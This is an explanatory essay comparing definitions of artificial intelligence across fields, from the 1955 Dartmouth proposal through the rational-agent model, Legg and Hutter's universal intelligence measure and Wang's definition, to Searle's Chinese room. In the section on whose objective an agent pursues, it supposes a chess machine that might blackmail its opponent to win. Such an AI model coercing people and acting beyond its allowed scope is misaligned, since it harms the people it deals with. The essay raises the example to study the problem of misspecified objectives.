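# How academic fields define artificial intelligence, and where the definitions conflict in practice

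## The term "artificial intelligence" and what a definition has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a branch of computer science that began in the United States in the 1950s. People now also use the term for a family of programming techniques, the products that contain them, the companies that sell those products, and a future machine that could match people at everything. Lawyers, doctors, soldiers, statisticians and sociologists have written definitions for their own purposes, and these definitions classify ordinary software differently. A regulator may count a program as AI when the engineer who wrote it does not. The computer scientist Pei Wang writes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that no definition is widely accepted and that some of the working definitions researchers use are incompatible with one another.

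### Where the name came from

In August 1955 four researchers asked for money to spend a summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had developed the statistical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be described exactly enough for a machine to "simulate it".

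Their topics included programming a computer to use language, networks of artificial neurons, measuring how much calculation a problem needs, machines that improve themselves, and the role of randomness in creative thought. Little connects these topics except the conjecture, which leaves "intelligence" undefined. The linguist Emily Bender, who considers the name to have been a marketing term from the start, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this is convenient, because anyone who offers a conjecture need not defend it or define its terms. The proposal does contain something close to a criterion, since the group hoped to make machines solve the kinds of problems "now reserved for humans". But once a machine solves such a problem, the problem is no longer reserved for humans, and it becomes unclear whether the machine still meets the criterion.

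McCarthy chose the term. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, and Shannon wanted a modest title with no hint of machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" with the summer project. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the field by philosophers and social scientists, he wrote that he also wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, so that he wouldn't have to either accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. McCarthy half remembered having heard the phrase before, and he may have. *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that the Oxford English Dictionary gives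 the 1955 proposal as the first use, but it also cites a 1792 commentary on Euclid in which the phrase means something like expert understanding. A reader of the post added the example of a robot from a 1951 science-fiction story.

The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 of the $13,500 that the group wanted, according to the historian Jonnie Penn, whose *Animo nullius* (2023) quotes a foundation officer who called it a "modest gamble". McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000. By his account, most of the guests that summer came for short stays that did not all overlap, and they did no real joint work and issued no report. He thought the meeting mattered mainly because it named the subject.

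Two of the guests, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had arrived with a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, already called their area "complex information processing". The phrase is in the subtitle of their 1956 paper *The Logic Theory Machine*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes their explanation of the term in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). In the quoted passages, it covers learning, problem solving and pattern recognition, behaviours that seem to defy simple description. Newell and Simon held that such a behaviour consists of a very large number of varied subprocesses. Each may be simple, and the complexity comes from the pattern in which they operate, with many of them only determining when others run.

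That account does not require a computer. In January 1956, while their machine was still on order, Newell and Simon wrote the parts of the program on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person acted as one subroutine or one piece of memory, and together they proved the theorems.

Simon objected to McCarthy's phrase partly because "artificial" sounds pejorative. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) listed his dictionary's synonyms for the word, including "sham" and "spurious". He admitted that the dictionary treatment of "simulation", another term his group used, was no more favorable, and he guessed that cleaning up the phrase "artificial intelligence" would be easier than getting rid of it. Newell (1984) wrote in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of Reports on Artificial Intelligence* that he liked the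 name the field had settled on.

"Complex information processing" describes what the programs do, and nobody would dispute that a given program does it. "Artificial intelligence" describes what the researchers hope to achieve, which McCarthy considered an advantage, so people can argue about whether a given program has achieved it. Shalizi thinks we would have far fewer myths if the field had used the duller name. He may be right, but people were telling stories about thinking machines well before 1955 and would hardly have stopped because the field had a different name.

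The founders also disagreed about what the machines were for. In the Dartmouth conjecture, "simulate" can mean reproducing how people think or just getting the same tasks done. McCarthy insisted on the second meaning in his review. He wrote that human behaviour interested his group only as a clue to effective methods, and that AI began as a branch of computer science, separate from psychology. He acknowledged that Newell and Simon worked on both.

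### What the words refer to now

The easiest way to separate the present meanings is to look at sentences in which only one of them fits.

In "She has a doctorate in AI", the term refers to a research field, with its own journals and with conferences that go back to 1969. Research in the field can continue without the label. Bender describes the "AI winters", periods when funders lost patience and the label went out of fashion. Researchers carried on with translation or image processing during those periods and called their work by those names.

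In the sentence "The hospital tried AI after ordinary statistics had failed," "AI" refers to a set of techniques with no obvious boundary. *A.I. go by many names* (2024) compares AI with the light bulb, which kept the same purpose when makers replaced the tungsten filament with a microchip. AI's purposes and technical designs both vary widely, so neither provides a stable basis for a definition, and "AI" becomes an umbrella term.

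In "We bought an AI to answer the phones," "AI" means a product, as the article "an" shows. In "AI needs more electricity than the grid can supply," it means an industry. In "AI will cure cancer or finish us off," it means an imagined future machine. That last meaning goes back to the field's beginning, when the Dartmouth group expected that a "truly intelligent machine" would improve itself.

Arguments go wrong when they switch from one meaning of the term to another. Suppose a minister reads that AI can predict the shapes of proteins, and then approves the purchase of AI for a tax office. The first AI is a specialised scientific program and the second may be a form-filling tool, so the success of the first is no evidence about the second. Bender points out that a shared label makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one versatile thing. This applies less now that a single model can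 translate, write programs and answer questions about a photograph, but it still holds for most software called AI.

### The jobs a definition can do

A definition of AI can serve several purposes, and how good it is depends on the purpose. The philosopher David Hitchcock distinguishes between reporting how others use a term, stipulating how to read it in a particular setting, and advocating a position. Anyone who has to run a survey or enforce a rule will also want a definition to sort cases into AI and not AI.

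In *Definition*, Hitchcock treats a report of usage as a hypothesis about what speakers have meant, which evidence can show to be false. An accurate dictionary entry for "AI" would have to list all the meanings above.

A stipulation can't be false in the way a report of usage can. If a contract stipulates that "software" includes the manuals, then for that contract it does. What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication falls between reporting and stipulating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes it as keeping some central uses of a word while stipulating the rest, to arrive at a good meaning for a given purpose. Most scholarly definitions of AI are like this, and scholars often misunderstand each other partly because their definitions keep different central uses.

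Sorting cases calls for an operational definition, which is a test or question that people can use to sort or count them. Hitchcock's example is the labour-force survey, whose designers must write a question that settles whether someone without a job counts as unemployed. The most important requirement is that two interviewers with the same case reach the same answer. Alan Turing did something similar in 1950. Language Log recounts that he refused to define "machine" and "think" by common usage, because an opinion poll would then decide whether machines can think. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden player and tries to tell whether it is a machine.

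Persuasion is the awkward job, because it is usually disguised as one of the others. Hitchcock notes that a person who insists that marriage is "by definition" between a man and a woman may be reporting a meaning and campaigning for it at once. AI vocabulary can persuade in the same way. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) includes an abstract setting out an argument by the philosophers and computer scientists Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni about words such as "hallucination" and "agent". They argue that speakers give these words a narrow technical definition, benefit from the human associations of the everyday word, and fall back on the narrow definition when someone objects.

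The usual complaint about a definition concerns its scope. It may be too wide, covering things it should not, too narrow, missing things it should cover, or both. Suppose a council bans vehicles from a park and defines a vehicle as anything with wheels. The ban then covers pushchairs but not snowmobiles. Definitions of AI fail in the same two ways. "A machine that does what once only people could do" includes pocket calculators. "A program that learns from data" excludes Newell and Simon's theorem prover, one of the very few working programs anyone could show at Dartmouth.

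But "should" in those sentences depends on a purpose. Including pushchairs is a mistake only because the council wanted to stop cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about definitions in general, noting that a commission drawing a border wants precision, while a supreme court ruling on who is a citizen wants fairness. So a critic who finds a definition of AI too wide has to say what purpose it is too wide for, which surprisingly many critics don't do.

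### Four technical terms

Software can get its behaviour in two basic ways, and many programs combine them. A **rule-based system** applies rules written by people and learns nothing from data. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, the best-known early chatbot, worked this way in 1966. Bender describes some of its rules, which swapped "you" and "I" in the user's sentence and put a stock phrase in front, so that a user who typed "You hate me" got back "What makes you think I hate you?" Rule-based systems can also be used for administration. In the 1980s the logician Robert Kowalski worked on turning the British Nationality Act into a rule-based program.

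The other way is **machine learning**, in which programmers choose a general form for the program and a method for adjusting it. The method then fits the program to a set of examples, called training data. The program should also work on cases outside that data, so developers hold some examples back to test it.

**Logistic regression** is a long-established statistical method for estimating a probability. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For example, a hypothetical lender might use a constant of −3, add 1 for each payment an applicant missed in the past year, and subtract 0.1 for each year in the same job. An applicant with two missed payments and five years in the job gets z = −3 + 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, which gives a probability of default of about 18 per cent. The method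 calculates the weights that make the lender's actual record of repaid and unpaid loans as probable as possible.

A **large language model**, the basis of current chatbots, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Shalizi describes it in statistical terms as a probability model of sequences of symbols, which developers fit by the same principle of making the observed data as probable as possible, but with far more adjustable weights. To produce text, the model takes the words so far, calculates how probable each possible continuation is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

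### Five ordinary systems

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to specific cases. The five familiar kinds of system below each get their behaviour in a somewhat different way.

- The benefits program decides whether a claimant qualifies for a payment and how much it should be. Officials have turned the regulations into conditions, such as a refusal if savings exceed a limit, and the program applies them one after another. The same claim always gets the same answer, and an official can point to the rule behind it.

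- The credit score comes from a logistic regression that a lender has fitted to its past loans. The program takes a few facts about an applicant, calculates a probability of default as in the example above, and converts it into points. The lender sets the cut-off below which it refuses a loan.

- The chess program looks ahead. It tries each legal move, each reply to it and so on for several turns, scores the positions it reaches with a formula that its programmers wrote (a queen is worth about nine pawns, for instance), and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. It learns nothing from earlier games, unlike the strongest chess programs of today, which score positions with a component that developers have trained on data.

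- The number-plate reader starts from a photograph of a passing car. One component, which its makers trained on many labelled pictures, finds the plate and recognises the characters on it. A second component, with no learning in it, looks up the result in a list, say of stolen cars, and raises an alert if it finds a match.

- The chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developers have trained further on people's judgements of good and bad answers. It treats the user's message as the start of a text and generates the continuation piece by piece. Because it normally picks each piece with some randomness, two people who type the same question may get different answers.

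## Computer science: machines that pursue goals well

Computer scientists often take their definition of AI from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995 and now in its fourth edition. Russell and Norvig began by comparing the definitions in eight textbooks from 1978 to 1993. They found that the definitions differed in whether they concerned how a machine thinks or how it behaves, and in whether they compared the machine with people or with an ideal, which Russell and Norvig call rationality.

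### The four-way grid

Combining the two differences gives a grid with four cells, which the US Congress later used in a statute. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for each cell, paraphrased below.

| | Thinking | Behaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Like people** | Deutsche Telekom: machines imitating the processes of human intelligence | Alan Turing Institute: making computers do things that take intelligence when people do them |
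| **Ideally** | Google: computer programming that learns and adapts | European Commission: systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals |

A human-thinking definition covers a chess program only if the program plays roughly as a person does, by considering a handful of promising moves. A human-behaviour definition ignores the inner workings, so ELIZA is a candidate because it kept up a conversation, even though its rules were crude. An ideal-thinking definition covers Newell and Simon's theorem prover, which derived its conclusions by valid steps of logic. Google's definition fits this category badly, because a program can learn and adapt without reasoning correctly. The Turing Institute's wording is the oldest of the four in substance. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, quotes a nearly identical sentence that Marvin Minsky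 wrote in 1968.

### Why the textbook chose the rational agent

Russell and Norvig define AI by ideal behaviour rather than by resemblance to humans. Their reasons resemble an engineer's reasons for not building aeroplanes that flap their wings. Wang also makes this comparison, arguing that flying and flying like a bird are different goals, and that an engineer who confuses them will reject good designs because they don't look like the original. The Turing test similarly rewards resemblance to humans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that a machine has to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass it. They also mention a judge who took a human player for a machine, on the grounds that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

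That leaves ideal thinking and ideal behaviour. Correct reasoning often helps an agent act well, but an agent can also act well without it. In the textbook's example, someone who touches a hot stove does well to pull their hand away without reasoning first. People also often have to act when no argument proves any one action right. A definition based on behaviour covers these cases and still includes reasoning where it helps.

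A **rational agent** perceives its surroundings and, given what it has perceived so far, acts to do best by a given objective, or to do best on average when the outcome is uncertain. An agent can therefore choose rationally and still fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive by luck, but yes was still the intelligent choice.

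Russell and Norvig now call this approach the standard model of AI, because it is so widespread. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) quotes their definition of AI as "the study and construction of agents that do the right thing", where the right thing depends on the objective "that we provide to the agent". Krafft and colleagues report that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney sorted 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and put 987 of them in the ideal row. This is rather circular evidence of the approach's dominance, since a textbook on rational agents will naturally cite research on rational agents. However, the AI researchers whom Krafft and colleagues surveyed also leaned towards this approach.

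This definition appeals to engineers because they can agree on whether a program did well without agreeing on what a mind is. The same vocabulary of percepts, actions and objectives also applies to games, factory robots and translation programs. But Wang notes that most textbooks, including Russell and Norvig's, organise their chapters by mental functions such as search, reasoning, learning and perception. He thinks this encourages researchers to build each function separately, on assumptions that don't fit together. The definition and the chapters therefore give students two different conceptions of the field.

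### One scale for every agent

The standard model lets an engineer check how well an agent does at a task, but not whether a superb chess program is more intelligent than a mediocre all-rounder. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for both. They started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features: an individual deals with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to learn because it doesn't fully know the environment in advance. They condensed these into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically.

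The agent sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a number, the reward, and the cycle repeats. This is the set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a machine, like a dog being trained with treats, may not understand an explanation of the task. In each round of their example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. A player who keeps count of the results will notice if the coins are biased and change the guess.

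An agent's score in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1, and there is no need for a separate rule for weighing late rewards against early ones.

They then have to combine the scores from infinitely many environments, which rules out equal weights. They give simple environments more weight. The complexity K of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short program can print it with a loop. A long random string usually has a large one. Each additional bit halves the weight, which makes it 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

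Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

Legg and Hutter argue that preferring simplicity is part of intelligence. An examiner who shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but hardly anyone would call 58 the intelligent answer.

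A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. (Real values of K would be far larger, and the real sum has infinitely many terms.) In the first, the agent presses one of two buttons each round. Only the left button gives a reward, which is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. In the second, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's, a press earns a reward only if it differs from the press before, with 1/2 for the second press, 1/4 for the third and so on. The third is a game of chess with a reward of 1 for a win.

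The chess program wins nine games in ten but can do nothing with buttons. The simple learner it is compared with can't play chess. The learner starts with a random button, repeats a press that has just earned a reward and switches after one that hasn't. In the first environment, it collects a total reward of 1 if it starts on the left and 1/2 if it starts on the right, so its expected total is 3/4. In the second, it earns a reward on every other press, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

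| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Alternating pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0009 | 0.229 |

The learner rates as about 260 times as intelligent as the chess program. Legg and Hutter similarly rate the universal intelligence of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as "very low", below that of a basic learner. They remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers stepped in. They are also unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses.

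AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment it might be in, giving more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but the general idea has persisted. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward is sufficient to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that researchers usually study separately.

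### What is wrong with the scale

No program can compute K. Being certain that a program is the shortest that will do a job requires knowing that no shorter one will ever finish the same job, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and reply that they have written a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If mathematicians defined randomness by the checks they have, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

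For a practical test, they suggest running agents in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness built a prototype of such a test, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The choice of reference machine is the more serious problem. Suppose someone swaps the machine in the toy case for one with the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes a single bit to describe while the two button games take 6 and 8 bits. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/64 and 1/256 for the button games. The chess program now scores 0.45 and the learner about 0.014, though neither program has changed. A theorem limits the difference in K between two machines to roughly the length of the program that makes one imitate the other. But a difference of nine bits was enough to change the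 scores here, and someone who can choose any machine can make any agent score highest.

Legg and Hutter's remedy is to allow only simple reference machines. They expect that switching between simple machines would hardly affect the ranking of very capable agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. They still claim that their measure depends on no subjective criteria, which seems overstated.

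*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. The paper is about decisions with missing data. For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The simplest guess is that they would have behaved like the applicants it accepted, but that guess is probably wrong.

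### Intelligence as coping with too little

Wang thinks a definition with no limit on computing power leaves out the reason anyone needs intelligence. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It must work in real time, which means new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. It must also be open, which means nobody restricts what it may encounter, including tasks for which it has no procedure.

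In this definition, a system adapts when it uses its own past experience to predict what will happen and to decide where to spend effort. Wang counts its adjustments as adaptive even if they make things worse because the future has stopped resembling the past. He contrasts intelligence with computation, by which he means carrying out a predetermined procedure from input to output. The opposite of intelligence is therefore a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct. Wang says an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one where conditions hardly change.

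The disagreement over resources predates Wang's article. In 2007, Legg and Hutter considered an earlier version of his definition and called the condition about resources either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if every real machine has limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. They also argued that it would be odd to deny that machines built on a vastly more powerful kind of computer were intelligent, and that nobody would call a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

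Wang answers that every test of intelligence he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit. People also don't usually call it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The rat example shows that people don't divide ability by brain size, but Wang doesn't claim that they do. His point is about method, and on that he is closer to ordinary usage. He concedes that Legg and Hutter are more exact. Using Carnap's criteria for a good scientific definition (similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity), he finds their definition admirable on exactness and simplicity but sees problems on the other two.

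In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a symposium of replies to Wang. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, doesn't want a single definition. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) worries that people will use a narrow one to dictate what counts as AI. He prefers the wording of a 2016 report he co-wrote for the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running Stanford project, which describes AI as a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by the way people sense, learn, reason and act, but typically work quite differently.

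Stone also observes that Wang's sentence makes sense only with the two and a half pages that explain it, so it fails Wang's own demand for exactness. That is fair, though Stone's definition is much less exact, because applying it requires knowing what inspired a program's makers. It works as an inclusive description of the field, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a particular program is AI. Stone thinks nobody should need to decide that, because AI is not one thing and policy should address particular technologies sector by sector.

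Rapaport complains that Wang has defined "intelligence" but not "artificial". He would define AI as the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition a computer can carry out. His more damaging objection concerns the line between intelligence and computation. AI programmers have always used heuristics, and a heuristic is itself a procedure that solves a similar problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. The chess program's scoring formula is a heuristic, because the program has no time to follow the game to its end. So the program works with too little time, as Wang requires, even though every step is predetermined.

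Other replies stayed closer to Wang. Crosby and Shevlin's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) would give success at tasks a slightly larger role, which fits how people apply the word "intelligence" to animals and human experts. Thórisson's *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020) keeps Wang's core and amends "adaptation" as its title indicates. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, returned to the standard model. His reply, as the blogger mkschleg summarises it in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

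### The moving frontier

Many people, including computer scientists, call a problem AI only until someone solves it, a usage that no textbook recommends. Rapaport credits the computer scientist Bertram Raphael with saying that AI is a collective name for problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". Krafft and colleagues quote a more bitter version from McCarthy, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

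This definition often matches how people talk. Legg and Hutter note that feats of memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence, and that computers turned out to be able to play chess, too, largely through brute-force search. But the definition doesn't work in practice, because a program could stop being AI when another team published a neater method, even though its own code hadn't changed, and a field that defined itself this way could never succeed at anything. Wang also mentions the opposite extreme, a proposal by two researchers to count all of computer science as AI, and asks why anyone would then need a separate name for AI.

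Wang's own definition may also have this problem. Rapaport reports Daniel Schlegel's comment that it avoids the problem only because it includes the word "capacity". Without that word, an action would stop being intelligent once the system understood the task well enough to need no further adaptation. For example, someone who had mastered long division would no longer show intelligence in doing it.

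The pattern continues now that chatbots can do so much. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, discusses a *Nature* commentary whose authors think that current AI is already generally intelligent. Will Conner, a reader who says he is no expert, replies that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations, and that large language models can't. It is hard to tell whether a condition like this adds a requirement or states what people meant all along. But it is new to the standard model, where the objective comes from outside and even a perfect agent needs no goals of its own.

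### The chess program and the credit score

The chess program introduced in the first section is plainly AI on the textbook's standard model, because it perceives a position, chooses among legal moves and pursues an objective that its programmers gave it. On Legg and Hutter's scale it scores very low, but the scale has no threshold for counting as AI. Wang would exclude it, because it searches through moves in a way its programmers fixed in advance and learns nothing from one game to the next. On the moving-frontier usage, it was AI for decades and stopped being AI around the time of Deep Blue's victory.

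The credit score is harder to classify because it is not obvious what the agent is. If the agent is only the formula, its one action is to report a probability, but including the lender's cut-off gives an agent that grants and refuses loans, and the standard model applies to it easily.

Whether a program learns is an equally awkward test of whether it is AI. The physicist David (2025), in *What is AI, what is it not*, explains that most machine learning, even when elaborate, amounts to choosing the function with the smallest average error on a set of data. Fitting a logistic regression does exactly this, with a particular measure of error. David nevertheless denies that AI is "glorified statistics", because statisticians mostly analyze data to study how things are related, while AI is largely about prediction. By that distinction, the same logistic regression is AI when a bank uses it to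 predict defaults and statistics when an economist uses it to find out why people default.

The program stops adapting once the lender has fitted the formula, so Wang would exclude the credit score along with the chess program. Refitting the formula periodically, the usual remedy, would not change this, because he wants a system that learns continuously as cases arrive. On Legg and Hutter's scale the finished formula scores close to zero, while the fitting method scores higher because it can find patterns in any suitable table of data. The moving-frontier definition never covered the credit score, because statisticians were using logistic regression before anyone called it AI.

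### The toaster

Wood and colleagues, who write about military uses of AI, reject Russell and Norvig's definition as too broad. They say a toaster "does the right thing" when it toasts bread properly, but is nothing like an artificial intelligence. They also dislike the phrase because readers interested in ethics or law will take "right" in a moral sense.

Russell and Norvig answer the first complaint in their own book. They grant that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display "4", but say this would hardly help anyone understand a calculator. They intend the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. In their view, AI deals with the interesting end of the range, where machines have plenty of computing power and must make nontrivial decisions.

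Sutton reaches much the same view by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 post in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. He answers that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps us understand its behaviour. By this test the toaster has no goal, since a description of the heating wire and the timer covers everything it does. The chess program does have one, because "It wants to win my queen" is a far better guide to its next move than a listing of its code would be. An online essay, *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, treats a robot vacuum cleaner like the toaster, because its designers built it to clean rooms and saying that the robot itself has a goal explains nothing further.

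This answer works well for a researcher but poorly for anyone who has to enforce a rule, because usefulness depends on the observer. An engineer who knows the chess program line by line may not find it useful to describe the program as having goals, while a child may find it useful to describe the toaster that way. Legg and Hutter's scale doesn't settle the matter either, though it gives the toaster a score close to zero.

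Wood and colleagues instead adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI as an engineered system that can produce outputs for objectives set by humans, learn from data and improve its own behaviour. This excludes the toaster, but if all the conditions are necessary, it also excludes the chess program, Newell and Simon's theorem prover and most of what AI researchers built in the first decades of the field.

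### Whose objective

In Floridi's definition the objectives are "human-defined", and in Russell and Norvig's they are the ones "that we provide". Neither phrase specifies which humans. In their fourth edition, Russell and Norvig say that the standard model is probably not the right one in the long run, because people can't state completely and correctly what they want. For example, a chess machine whose only objective was winning, and which could act beyond the board, might try to blackmail its opponent. This concern is about the gap between what a machine pursues and what people want, and it treats people as though they all wanted one thing.

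Legg and Hutter treat the goal as part of the environment, which generates the rewards. They concede that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but say the simpler picture is sufficient for their purposes. It probably is sufficient for measuring an agent, but the resulting definition of intelligence leaves out who designed the rewards.

The lender chose which outcome the credit score predicts and set the cut-off to suit its own balance sheet. When the program turns down someone who would have repaid, the lender loses some interest and the applicant may lose a home, but only the lender's loss counts towards the objective. A public lender that wanted to reach poorer borrowers could use the same formula with a lower cut-off and accept many of the applicants the first lender rejected. Both programs would be doing the right thing in Russell and Norvig's sense.

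## Cognitive science: AI as a theory of mind or a stand-in for human thought

The standard model judges a program by how well it acts, but many cognitive scientists care more about whether it works the way a person does. Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists, anthropologists and computer scientists, took shape in the 1970s. A 1978 diagram shows the field as a hexagon with one discipline at each corner. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) note in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that some versions label one corner "artificial intelligence" and others label the same corner "computer science". They also quote Herbert Simon, who said in 1983 that one goal of AI was to get computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and the other was to simulate people on computers to find out how people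 work.

### The program as a theory

Simon's goal of simulating people makes sense only if a computer can resemble a mind in some relevant way. Newell and Simon described that resemblance in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976).

They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions. An expression is a structure built from symbols, and a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a charge in a memory chip. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the machine affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. If an expression designates a process, the machine can interpret the expression by carrying out that process. Ordinary general-purpose computers do all of this.

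The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough could be organised further to show general intelligence. General intelligent action here means action with the same scope as a human being's. In any real situation, the system can act in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

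Newell and Simon thought evidence could refute the physical symbol system hypothesis, and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which told doctors what kind of cause to look for. To test sufficiency, researchers built programs for tasks that call for intelligence. To test necessity, psychologists recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and programmers tried to write programs that followed the same steps.

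Many ideas for the General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, came from such recordings. The program compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference and applies an operation that reduces it. Someone solving 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 this way notices an unwanted 2x on the right and subtracts it from both sides, then subtracts 3 from both sides to remove the unwanted 3 on the left, and divides by 3 to get x = 4.

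A program can do well at a task and still be a poor theory of how people do it. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs sometimes searched a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred and relied on about 50,000 remembered patterns. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov using the kind of brute-force search they had considered an unpromising route to good chess, but psychologists learned little from its victory about how he thinks.

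### Strong and weak AI

The philosopher John Searle accepted programs as tools for studying the mind but denied that they could be minds. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) called the view he accepted weak AI and the view he rejected strong AI. Weak AI holds that the computer is a powerful tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind more precisely. Searle later made a comparison with computer models of the weather, quoted on a page of MIT's Open Learning Library. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that the program thereby explains human thinking.

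Many people now use "strong AI" to mean a machine as capable as a person. Searle's use of the term was not about capability, since his argument assumes that the machine performs perfectly.

Searle used the example of a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he hands out answers as good as a native speaker's, with no idea what the stories are about. Since he does everything the computer does, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

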